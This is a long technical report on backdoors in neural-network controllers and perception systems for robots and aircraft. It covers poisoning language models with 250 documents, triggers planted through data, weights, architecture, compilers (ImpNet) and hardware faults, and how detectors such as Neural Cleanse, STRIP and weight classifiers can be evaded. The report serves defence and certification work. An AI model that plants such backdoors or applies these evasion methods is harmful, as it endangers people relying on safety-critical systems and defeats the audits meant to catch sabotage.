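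The attack met the researchers' criteria for both harm and concealment in 40 of 45 combinations of task, safety method and poisoning frequency. Some of the successes were marginal. In one, the average cost with the trigger present was 25.25, barely over the limit, and the variation between runs was larger than the average. Four of the five failures came at the lowest of these frequencies, when one training run in 25 contained the trigger.

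### Backdoored robot controllers

*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) comes closest to a small flight controller in the number of inputs its network takes, which is also five: the robot's position (two numbers), its heading, and the position of its destination (two numbers). The network outputs the speeds of two wheels. It learned to drive a simulated robot, which checks stock in a shop and returns to a charger, by imitating a conventional controller.

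The trigger is a 20 cm square around the charger, so nobody has to be present to activate the backdoor. The attacker needs no poisoned data, because they add a second small network after training, through the supply chain or a software update. That network multiplies both wheel speeds by a number that is normally 1.

In the first scenario, the multiplier dropped to almost 0 inside the square, and the robot stopped about 9 cm from the charger. In the second, it jumped to about 10, and the robot suddenly accelerated. The researchers measured how far the multiplier strayed from normal, as a fraction of its full range. This deviation was 0.901 inside the square and 0.011 outside it in the first scenario, and 0.925 inside and 0.034 outside in the second. Because the multiplier in the second scenario ranged from 1 to 10, a deviation of 0.034 is an average error of about 0.3. Wheel speeds outside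 the square were therefore off by roughly 30% on average, which a careful tester might notice.

Younesi and colleagues concede that a few lines of ordinary code could do the same job, but they argue that a code audit would be more likely to find them. Design reviewers might still question an unexplained second network, whereas a backdoor in the main network's weights would leave no extra component to find.

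Simulation leaves out poor lighting, sensor noise and changes in the angle from which the camera views the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues report the first reinforcement-learning backdoor to carry over from a simulator to a physical robot. Their small wheeled robot, based on the TurtleBot, normally waited for another robot to cross an intersection, but when the trigger was present, it accelerated and crashed.

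Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, more fully measured the effect of leaving the simulator. They trained a controller for a TurtleBot3, a robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner, and used a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. The attacker could change what the camera recorded but not the laser readings, which differed every time the robot passed. The attack therefore trained the controller to respond to a family of patches. The table gives results on the real robot for two common training algorithms, PPO and TRPO. "Normal" is the share of runs without the trigger in which the robot reached its goal, and "attack" is the share of runs with the trigger in which it did what the attacker intended.

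| Attack | PPO: normal | PPO: attack | TRPO: normal | TRPO: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

With PPO, replacing the family with a single fixed patch cut the new attack's success to 43.4%. Increasing the share of poisoned training steps from 5% to 15% raised success only to 89.4%, and normal performance fell to 81.6%.

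The study describes an attacker who can change only a small fraction of the training data. But its procedure also adds training steps that push the weights directly towards the action the attacker wants, which requires control of the training program. The results are best read as showing what an insider could achieve, and probably overstate what someone could do by altering the data alone.

### The nearest study on aircraft

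In *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a standard image classifier trained on images that a drone would use to find a landing pad. They filmed pads from a custom-built hybrid aircraft, extracted more than 5,000 images, and used 60% of them for training. They added the trigger, a small chessboard pattern, to 30% of the training images. The classifier was right on 96.4% of clean images and 73.3% of images with the pattern.

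This study is weak evidence about flight control. Its network only classifies pictures, so the study can't show what a wrong answer would do to a landing. Poisoning 30% of the images is a lot, yet the classifier was still right on nearly three-quarters of the images with the trigger. The researchers also give no figure for a clean classifier on images with the chessboard, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the pattern itself making images harder to classify.

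### What 250 poisoned documents mean for a small network

The strongest evidence on how much data an attacker needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

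The researchers found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attacker needed. In one of their tests, further training on clean data alone gradually weakened a backdoor.

A small number of poisoned images can plant a backdoor even when the rest of a large training dataset is clean. An aviation supplier who promises that at least 99.9% of its images are sound has therefore not ruled out a backdoor. Auditing a sample may not help much either. If 250 images in a million are bad, an inspector who checks 1,000 at random has about a 78% chance of finding none of them.

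The number 250 itself is no guide to how many poisoned examples it would take to backdoor a controller. Even the smallest of these language models has over 35,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and each poisoned document contained about 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas one ACAS Xu example is a handful of numbers. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. The controller studies mostly report poisoning as a percentage, from 0.3% of recorded runs (Dai and colleagues) to 30% of images (Ahmari and colleagues), so they don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters.

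Even a tiny network can have room for a backdoor. The extra network that Younesi and colleagues added recognised its trigger well with only about 4,600 weights and biases. An ACAS Xu network with the six hidden layers that Kashyap and colleagues describe has nearly three times that many, although it needs most or all of them for its real job.

How easily an attacker can reach the training data is a bigger difference. Anyone can publish a web page that ends up in a language model's training text. Even there, Anthropic says in its account of the study that the attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data, more than the number of documents. ACAS Xu's training examples come from a table that its engineers calculated, so an attacker would need access to the project or its tools. A vision system such as PilotEye falls in between, depending on who collects and labels the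 images.

### From small robots to certified aircraft

These results deserve to be taken seriously because the method does not depend on using simple test systems. By definition, a backdoor requires only a trainable function and an attacker with access to its training. Backdoors have worked with different training algorithms, with both continuous commands and short lists of actions, and in networks with as few as five inputs. The triggers have included positions and traffic situations that an attacker could reproduce in the air. Developers most naturally collect evidence of good average performance, which is almost no help in determining whether a backdoor is present.

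However, the experiments leave out nearly everything that surrounds a component on an aircraft. The TurtleBot3 moved indoors at no more than 0.22 metres per second, among stationary obstacles, with no pilot or independent monitor to override it. No certification team examined the controllers. The older attacks, which researchers had developed mainly in simulation, succeeded in only 12% to 57% of runs on the real robot, so a high score in a simulator is a poor guide to success in flight. In every study the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the results don't show how often real attackers try to do so.

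ACAS Xu has a further protection because engineers can compare the finished network with the original table, which would expose any backdoor wide enough to cover a point on the table's grid. A narrower backdoor could sit between grid points, but to trigger it the attacker would have to fly a drone into a tiny region of distance, angles and speeds, and perhaps hold it there for several seconds. Engineers have no such table for checking a camera network, and placing a printed pattern or painting a roof is much easier than flying an exact approach, so backdoors are probably most practical today in perception networks.

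The robot experiments are reason to treat a planted backdoor as a realistic possibility for any learned component whose training an outsider or a dishonest insider could influence. The success rates from those experiments should not be used in an aircraft's safety assessment, because they would change with the sensors, the training data and the attacker's access. A more informative experiment would hide backdoors in some copies of a realistic avionics network and give all the copies to a verification team that didn't know which were clean.

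## Where flaws can enter the supply chain, and what provenance checks can show

In the backdoor experiments, the attacker already had access to the training data, the training program or the finished weights. In an aircraft project, many organisations share that access. The *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Supply Chain Recommendations Report*, written in 2020 by staff from Boeing, GE and L3Harris for the US aerospace trade association AIA, describes main contractors with many suppliers, each with further tiers of its own. Customers can audit firms that work mainly in aviation, but they have much less control over off-the-shelf products and open-source software, and most of the common tools for building neural networks are open source.

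Provenance is a checkable record of where data, weights and tools came from and who changed them. How much it can prove about a flaw depends on where in the supply chain the flaw entered.

### One network, from the camera to the aircraft

Suppose a company is building a network to spot other aircraft in camera images. It buys some of the images, pays a contractor to label them, and starts from weights that another organisation trained on everyday photographs. Its engineers then train the network further, compress it, and compile it into instructions for the aircraft's processor.

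| Stage | Who could change what | Would later tests notice? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | The supplier could add or alter some | Only if many test images are affected | Hashes and signatures from collection onwards |
| Labels | A labeller could mark an aircraft as empty sky | Widespread errors yes, a few targeted ones no | A second labeller, and a signed record of who labelled what |
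| Pre-trained weights | The publisher could plant a backdoor | Unlikely | The publisher's assurances, or training from scratch |
| Training library | A contributor or intruder could alter the program | Unlikely | Fixed, hashed versions and repeated training |
| Model file | Anyone able to replace it could change the weights or layout, or add code | Only obvious changes | Signature, and comparison with the approved design |
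| Compression | The toolmaker could alter the result | Only tests of the compressed network could | Repeating the compression |
| Compiler | Its developer or distributor could add instructions | Very unlikely | Reviewed compiler source, and tracing machine code to source |
| Processor | A chipmaker could alter the circuit, or someone nearby could disturb it | Very unlikely | Control over parts, and duplicate calculations |
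| Update | An intruder or maintainer could load a different version | Only if someone repeats the tests | Signature and version check on the aircraft |

The ACAS Xu prototype has a shorter supply chain, because its training data came from a computed table and it needed no images, labellers or pretrained weights. Its later stages are much the same.

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) mapped the points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and the points where a defender could look for it. They conclude that defenders can reliably detect some backdoors only at the stage where an attacker inserts them. An audit of the training images, for example, can't find a backdoor that a compiler adds later.

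Clean images also don't protect against a tampered training program. Clifford and colleagues cite an attack that changed only the order in which a network saw its training data. It succeeded 45% of the time on average, with a range of 16% to 91%. In December 2022, an outsider got a malicious component into test builds of PyTorch, a major library that Clifford and colleagues say was downloaded over 15 million times in a month. That component isn't known to have altered any models, but code running in the same place could have done so.

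Compression can activate a flaw that is already in the weights. One published backdoor stays dormant in the full-precision network and starts working after quantization, with a success rate above 99% in Clifford and colleagues' comparison. The compression tool in this case has not been tampered with, so the company could repeat the compression and get exactly the same file without detecting the backdoor.

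Updates bring back the risks of every earlier stage. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells developers to protect software that crews load on the aircraft against corruption and partial loading, and to provide a way to verify its part number. These measures protect against accidents better than against sabotage, since an attacker can change the weights without changing the part number. Engineers who modify approved software must also analyse what the change affects and what they need to verify again. Retraining can change every weight, so it is hard to justify repeating only some of the tests afterwards.

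### Malicious code in model files

Model deserialization attacks are possible because some common file formats can store instructions as well as weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes how researchers hid system commands in models saved with TensorFlow, another major library. The commands ran when the models were loaded and did not change their predictions, so accuracy tests would not have detected them.

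The attack would first compromise the developer's computer, because the aircraft normally runs a compiled program and never opens the original file. But malicious code there could alter the training data, the weights or the test results, all of which affect the software that runs on the aircraft. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing formats that store only numbers, permitting only a fixed list of operations, and opening outside files on an isolated machine.

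Childress and colleagues list several incidents on public repositories, including a February 2024 case of malware in models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. They also cite figures from the security company Protect AI, whose scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on the site and raised about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" findings across 51,700 models. The 352,000 findings appear to cover every kind of problem the scanner looks for, and a suspicious finding isn't necessarily an attack.

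Some of the findings concerned hidden branches in a network's layout. The scanner flagged a public file called SoccerTwos as suspicious for this reason. No public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the branches in these files. The incidents are good evidence that malicious files reach public repositories, but they don't establish that working layout backdoors are in circulation.

### Backdoors in the layout of a network

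A network's architecture is its layout: which layers it has and how they connect. An architectural backdoor is an extra path in that layout. In simplified form, the network computes

$$F(x) = \bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\,f(x) + g(x)\,a$$

where $f$ is the ordinary network, $a$ is the attacker's output, and $g$ is a trigger detector that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights in $f$. If the attacker has built $g$ from fixed operations with no adjustable weights, training leaves it alone.

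Retraining a network on clean data may not remove a backdoor built into its architecture. In an experiment that Childress and colleagues cite, researchers erased all the weights of an image classifier with an architectural backdoor and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. After the same treatment, a conventional backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. A company that borrows a network's architecture and trains its own weights therefore avoids backdoors in the original weights, but can still inherit one in the architecture.

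The extra path is visible in the exported file, so engineers can look for it by comparing that file with the approved design and investigating any layer or connection that doesn't belong. In one experiment, removing the extra branch cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 2%. But people often miss such branches when they review a network unaided. In another study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added one. Childress and colleagues warn that automated comparison can also miss logic that an attacker has distributed across many parts of the network. If the attacker wrote the approved design, the comparison will find no difference.

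Small flight networks should be much easier to inspect than the systems in these experiments. An ACAS Xu network is a stack of layers, each connected only to the next, so any side branch would be out of place. Vision networks are harder to inspect because many have legitimate connections that skip layers, and an attacker can hide a path among them. Some developers also use a program to search for a good network layout. An attacker who changed how the program scores layouts could steer it towards a vulnerable design without altering the training images.

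### ImpNet, a backdoor added by the compiler

A machine-learning compiler turns a network into a graph of operations and converts that graph into machine code. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to add a trigger detector to the graph, an attack they call ImpNet. When the detector finds the trigger, the compiled program replaces the network's output with the attacker's. In their tests, the attack worked on every input with the trigger and had no effect on the others. It doesn't change the network's weights, so a developer who compares them with the originals will find no difference.

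The detector checks a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a pattern. Each of the 300 values either matches a reference or doesn't, so there are $2^{300}$ possible patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Even a tester who knew exactly what kind of trigger to expect couldn't find it by trial and error.

This trigger would be difficult to use against an aircraft's camera. It changes the pixels by only one brightness step, and Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that random noise or image compression could disable it. An attacker would probably have to alter the image digitally after the camera takes it. But a malicious compiler could add a detector for a cruder trigger, such as a particular encounter geometry in a network with only five inputs.

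The added code is also hard to find. The researchers examined an infected language model and found about 600 extra lines in a function of about 12,000, within a program of tens of thousands. They consider detection intractable in general, but possible for someone who already knows the details of the attack.

DO-178C's checks on conventional software would only partly help. ImpNet's detector runs on every input, so the search for code that never ran in testing would miss it. At level A, developers must also verify machine code that they can't trace to source code, which might well expose the detector. But the first learned components to be approved will probably be at level C or D, where the standard doesn't require this check.

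Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify. Makers of small flight networks may be able to avoid machine-learning compilers. A ReLU network needs only multiplication, addition and a cut-off at zero, which engineers can write in a short, readable C program. They would still have to trust the C compiler. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. But C compilers have a long history in avionics, and researchers have built one with a computer-checked proof that its translations are correct.

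### Backdoors that a hardware fault activates

An attacker can trigger a backdoor by disturbing the processor rather than through the network's input. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to disturbances such as an electromagnetic pulse beside the chip or a brief drop in its supply voltage. The disturbance changes one value inside the network during a calculation, and the network then gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker must have planted the backdoor beforehand, either by poisoning the training data or by leaving the data clean and editing the finished weights.

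The experiments used small image classifiers on a common microcontroller, not avionics. The backdoor worked every time a disturbance produced the right internal change, while the same change had almost no effect on a clean network. Producing the change with an electromagnetic pulse was less reliable and often took several attempts. Hommes and colleagues also tried four published methods of detecting backdoors. On the network for colour photographs, three detected the backdoor when its trigger was in the image, but none did when the trigger was deep inside the network.

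An attacker would need access to the supply chain, an identical chip to practise on, and equipment close to the target while the target is running. On an airliner in flight, the attacker would have to hide this equipment beside the avionics, and someone able to do that might have easier ways to cause harm.

Repeating a vulnerable operation and comparing the results is a fairly simple countermeasure to the attack. Hommes and colleagues protected one memory operation this way, and none of their 500 attempted faults succeeded, although two well-timed faults could still get past the check. A second aircraft computer should also help, even though it holds the same weights, because a local pulse would probably disturb only one of the two and make their outputs disagree.

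### What hashes, signatures and records prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With a sound modern method, changing even one pixel in a dataset changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A digital signature is made with a secret key and lets anyone check whether the holder of that key signed a particular file.

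| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash | The data match the version that produced the reference hash | Whether that version was clean |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed exactly this file | Whether the signer was honest, and whether a thief had the key |
| Signed change log | Which key holder made each recorded change | Whether the changes were right, and what happened before the log began |
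| AI bill of materials | What the supplier says went into the model | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Repeatable training | The stated data, program and settings produce these weights | Whether those ingredients were sound |

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but the file may already have been flawed. Suppose a supplier compiles a harmless network with an infected compiler and signs the result in good faith. The signature will pass the check on every aircraft that loads the program. Clifford and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who relies on a signature is relying on the signer's whole supply chain. An old signature also stays valid after engineers discover a flaw, so an aircraft needs to check that the version is current.

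In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). It recommends that developers hash their datasets and sign the original version, and that anyone who later changes the data sign the revision. The record should be a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. If an engineer permanently crops or flips an image, the new version should get a separate entry. The guidance isn't binding, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations such as critical infrastructure operators to review it.

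These records are most useful after someone has found a problem. If an inspector discovers a deliberately wrong label, a signed log shows which account entered it. The company can then recheck everything else from the same source and work out which models used the affected images. The log is much less useful for finding the first bad label, particularly if a trusted person entered it.

The agencies also suggest that buyers ask the suppliers of data and pre-trained models to certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. An honest supplier can sign this even if its product contains a backdoor it hasn't discovered. The certification is probably useful mainly because it makes the supplier investigate and gives the buyer someone to hold responsible.

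An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, which might include datasets, pre-trained weights, libraries and compression tools, with their versions and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. If a library is found to be compromised, a company with such a list can quickly see which of its models are affected. However, the company can't tell from the list alone whether the supplier left anything out.

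Repeatable training offers stronger evidence because it tests the supplier's account. If $D$ is the data, $C$ the training program with its settings, and $r$ the random numbers it uses, then the weights are

$$w = \text{Train}(D, C, r)$$

An independent team runs the same training and checks whether it gets the same weights $w$. A match rules out undeclared data or later edits to the weights. Computers round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, so to get an exact match the team has to fix that order, the software versions and usually the type of hardware. Repeating the training for all 45 ACAS Xu networks should take little computation, since each has only some thousands of weights.

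Two teams that use the same compromised library will get the same backdoor, and their results will match exactly. Using a different library for the second run avoids that problem but generally produces different weights, so the teams can compare only how the two networks behave on test inputs, which is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. Childress and colleagues discuss a related method for outsourced training, in which several cloud providers that don't cooperate with one another run the same job and the customer compares the intermediate results. This protects against a dishonest provider, but not against bad data that the customer sent to all of them.

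The later stages are easier to repeat. An auditor with the final weights can compress and compile them again in minutes or hours, then compare the results with the supplier's files. For this to work, the supplier must record the hashes of every input to a stage and of its output.

### When a tool needs qualification

Aviation already has rules for development tools. RTCA's DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), defines a tool as a program that helps to develop, transform, test, analyse, produce or modify another program, its data or its documentation. Its examples include compilers and automatic code generators, and the definition also covers training libraries and AI coding assistants. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for a particular use on a particular project.

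Developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the consultancy AFuzion, adds that this verification must follow DO-178C's verification process. According to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a tool that isn't used to meet any of the standard's objectives needs no qualification.

If a tool needs qualification, the rigour required depends on what an error in the tool could do, as Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

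| Software level | Tool could put an error into the software | Checking tool whose result also justifies cutting other work | Other checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code style checker belongs in the last column, while a training library belongs in the first because it produces the weights used in flight. If the developer of a level C traffic detector used those weights without verifying them, they would need to qualify the library at TQL-3. Qualifying a large open-source project that changes constantly would be daunting, so developers have a strong incentive to verify the weights instead.

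European regulators accept this reasoning for AI-based tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

A neural network is hard to verify fully because reviewers have to rely on tests, which cover only a sample of what the network might do. A program compiled with ImpNet would contain a backdoor and still pass any realistic set of tests. Independent testing is therefore good evidence that a compiler or library has no accidental errors that affect normal operation, but weak evidence that nobody has sabotaged it.

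Tool qualification does not solve this problem either, because it is also mainly a defence against honest mistakes, but it could make sabotage harder. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's requirements must describe everything the tool does, and the developer must analyse any function that the user didn't ask for. A saboteur would leave the hidden function out of the description, but would then have to keep reviewers and testers from finding it.

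### Code written by AI assistants

AI coding assistants are easier to deal with than training libraries because they mostly write conventional code, which people can read. If an assistant writes the C program that runs a network, engineers can review each line, trace it to a requirement and test it as they would a colleague's work. The assistant then may not need qualification under EASA's reasoning. Qualifying one would be very hard, because nobody can write down everything that a general-purpose language model does.

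The argument depends on the quality of the review, which may be poor. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. Those assistants were older, and current ones write much better code, but this may well make reviewers less careful because they will find fewer mistakes.

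Code that passes an automated checker still needs careful review. DO-178C requires developers to follow a coding standard, and *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) uses an automatic tool to test AI-generated code against a widely used one, MISRA C++. Such tools are good at finding constructs that the standard forbids, but a hidden instruction to ignore one sensor on certain dates could comply with every rule. *Generation and Verification* (2026), which examines an AI coding agent for cars, found that the agent's C code scored better than production code by human engineers. It attributed the difference to the checkers' scoring criteria rather than to better code quality.

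The case for skipping qualification is weaker when the assistant also does the checking. If one model writes the code, the tests and the review, it may misread a requirement the same way in all three, so the tests would pass despite the error and the verification would not be independent. If the assistant's review replaced a human one, the assistant would fall under the table's columns for checking tools, and its developer would have to show that it reliably catches errors. It is safer for engineers to write the tests from the requirements, without seeing the assistant's code.

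Aviation has no finished rules specifically for AI-based tools. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list these tools as a line of work for 2024 to 2027, separate from EASA's main AI rulemaking. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), the draft international standard ISO 22440 includes an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. However, it is a general functional safety standard and was not written for aircraft.

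## Searching a trained model for hidden behaviour

Provenance records can't reveal a flaw that entered before the records began, or one that an honest supplier unknowingly signed, so someone has to examine the finished network. The simplest way is to run it on many inputs and look for wrong answers.

### How many tests it takes

Take the ACAS Xu trigger region described earlier, which spans 2% of the range of each of the five inputs and so fills a share $v = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$ of the input space. If testers pick inputs uniformly at random, $n$ tests hit the region at least once with probability $1-(1-v)^n$. For a 95% chance of a hit, they need

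$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-v)} \approx \frac{3}{v} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{8}$$

or about 940 million tests. That is less daunting than it sounds. A pass through a network this small takes about 13,000 multiplications, so one graphics processor could probably finish the job in minutes. But the count rises steeply as the region shrinks.

| Width of the trigger in each input | Share of the input space | Random tests for a 95% chance |
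|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| 2% | $3.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 940 million |
| 1% | $10^{-10}$ | 30 billion |
| 0.1% | $10^{-15}$ | 3 million billion |

Testers also have to distinguish the hidden behaviour from ordinary errors. In 940 million tests, they can expect to trigger it about three times. If the network disagrees with the original lookup table in 3% of situations, the same tests will produce about 28 million ordinary disagreements. Testers could check the most dangerous disagreements first, such as strong turns towards the intruder, but some ordinary errors may look just as dangerous.

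Sampling on a grid instead of at random can reduce the number of tests. A grid with 50 evenly spaced values for each input has about 313 million points, a third of the random count. Any box-shaped region of the stated size must contain at least one of these points, whereas the random tests have a 95% chance of hitting it. The guarantee fails if the region is narrower than the grid spacing in even one input.

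Testers can also concentrate on encounters where a wrong advisory could cause a collision, since an attacker would want the trigger there. If such encounters make up 1% of the input space, the number of random tests needed falls to 9.4 million. Sampling from ordinary air traffic is less effective, because an attacker would avoid encounters that happen often. If the trigger depends on only two of the inputs, about 7,500 random tests are enough.

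A guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously with its input, so they must start to shift somewhere near the edge of the trigger region, and a program can follow that slope into the region. If the slope is steep and narrow, the program can't detect it until its tests are already close to the region.

Guided search can also look for triggers that unfold over time. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a search for the sequence of opponent moves that most lowers a trained controller's total reward, using as few simulated runs as possible. The search can start from any point in a run, so it isn't limited to triggers that appear at the beginning. For ACAS Xu, this would mean searching over the manoeuvres of an intruding drone. The method treats any sequence that leads to a low reward as a trigger, so it would also find unintentional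 flaws in the controller. This is useful for aircraft because an attacker could exploit those flaws too.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Other detectors look for traces that a backdoor leaves in a network. Much of the evidence about them comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026).

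Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, works backwards from the network's answers to a possible trigger. For each class $t$ that the network can output, a program searches for the smallest patch that turns every image into that class. It solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

where $\Delta$ is the pattern on the patch and $m$ marks which pixels it covers. The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the answer $t$ for the altered images, and the second is small when the patch is small. The program then compares the patches for all the classes. Making a clean network read every road sign as a speed limit should require changing much of each image. If a small sticker is enough for one class and not for the others, that class is suspect.

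The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on almost any image. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can miss triggers spread across the whole image, such as a slight warping. Later methods partly address this. FeatureRE looks for the trigger in the values inside the network instead of in the pixels, and UNICORN searches both.

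How well these methods recover a trigger depends heavily on its type. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which 100 people tried to identify triggers that a tool called FEUD had reconstructed from an image classifier, choosing from eight options for each. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time and a smiley face 82% of the time. When the trigger was a texture applied to the whole image, such as wood grain or elephant skin, they were right only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

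Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to a controller with five inputs. If a program replaces the distance with a very large value, any ACAS Xu network should advise "clear of conflict", because that is the correct advisory. A small change that produces the same advisory for every input is therefore not evidence of tampering. The method also relies on comparing classes, and there are only five advisories to compare. It is even less suited to finding a trigger that is a real encounter geometry, because such a trigger fixes all five input values at once instead of adding a patch to another input.

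### Mixing inputs

STRIP, which EASA has also mentioned, checks each input while the network is in use. It blends the incoming image with several clean images, runs the network on the blends, and measures how much the answers vary. The measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$. Blending a normal photograph of a stop sign with other pictures usually produces a range of uncertain answers, so the entropy is high. If the sign has a trigger sticker on it, the sticker may still dominate every blend, and the network keeps giving the attacker's answer with confidence. STRIP rejects inputs with unusually low entropy.

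STRIP relies on the trigger surviving blending and overriding everything else in the picture. Blending makes little sense when the input is a few physical measurements. Suppose one intruder is 170 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose and another is 170 degrees to the right. Both are almost directly behind, but averaging the two angles puts an intruder dead ahead. Averaging would also move the input out of a narrow trigger region, so the backdoor wouldn't activate and STRIP would detect nothing unusual.

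### Looking at activations and training data

A third approach examines the values that pass through the hidden layers, called activations. The developer runs all the training examples with a given label through the network, records the activations in a late layer, and looks for a separate cluster or an unusual direction of spread. Images of real speed-limit signs should produce similar activations. Stop signs that an attacker has relabelled as speed limits may form a separate cluster, because the network responds to the sticker on them.

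To use this method, the developer needs the training data. It can find only backdoors that came from that data, not those added by editing the finished weights or tampering with the compiler. The number of inputs matters less, since the analysis uses the hidden layers. But a collision-avoidance network may have natural clusters, such as rare encounters at very high speed, and an analyst would have to tell these apart from poisoned ones. For ACAS Xu, it would be simpler to recalculate the table independently and compare every training example with it.

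Researchers have also tried to find a "backdoor feature" inside a language model. One TrojAI team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of more interpretable features, and compared texts with and without a trigger word. The trigger word changed the features, but a harmless word changed them about as much. Simpler tools called linear probes could detect when a backdoor was active, but the researchers had to train them on examples containing the known trigger, and a defender usually has no such examples.

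### Classifying models by their weights

The remaining family of detectors examines the suspect network's weights without running it on any input. The defender trains many clean networks and many backdoored ones, summarises the weights of each as a list of statistics, and trains a second program to tell the two groups apart. Since a network's nodes can be reordered without affecting its output, the program must first sort the weights into a standard order.

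Of the four approaches, weight analysis best suits a small controller. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast and worked best on small models with a good reference set, but got much worse as models grew. An ACAS Xu network is small enough that a defender could train thousands of examples with little compute. However, the method relies on the suspect network's backdoor resembling those in the defender's examples, and those examples would contain only the kinds of backdoor the defender had thought of.

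A related method needs only the suspect network. The defender trains several "student" networks to imitate it and compares the sizes of their weights with the original's. Students trained without the trigger shouldn't learn the backdoor, so a backdoored network tends to differ more from its students than a clean one does. According to Reese and colleagues, this was among the most successful methods when data were scarce.

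Attackers who know which detector a defender will use are generally better at evading it, which is why Choudhary and colleagues describe the field as a cat-and-mouse cycle.

### What the TrojAI programme found

In each round of TrojAI, evaluators led by NIST built clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors that NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered text, object detection, simulated controllers, malware detection and large language models.

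The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Strong detectors reached 0.94 in an object-detection round and 0.95 in a round on models that spot malicious PDF files. In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored 1.0.

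The perfect scores were for backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, as that round required. When evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made much less difference, and the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work only occasionally may therefore sometimes be harder to catch.

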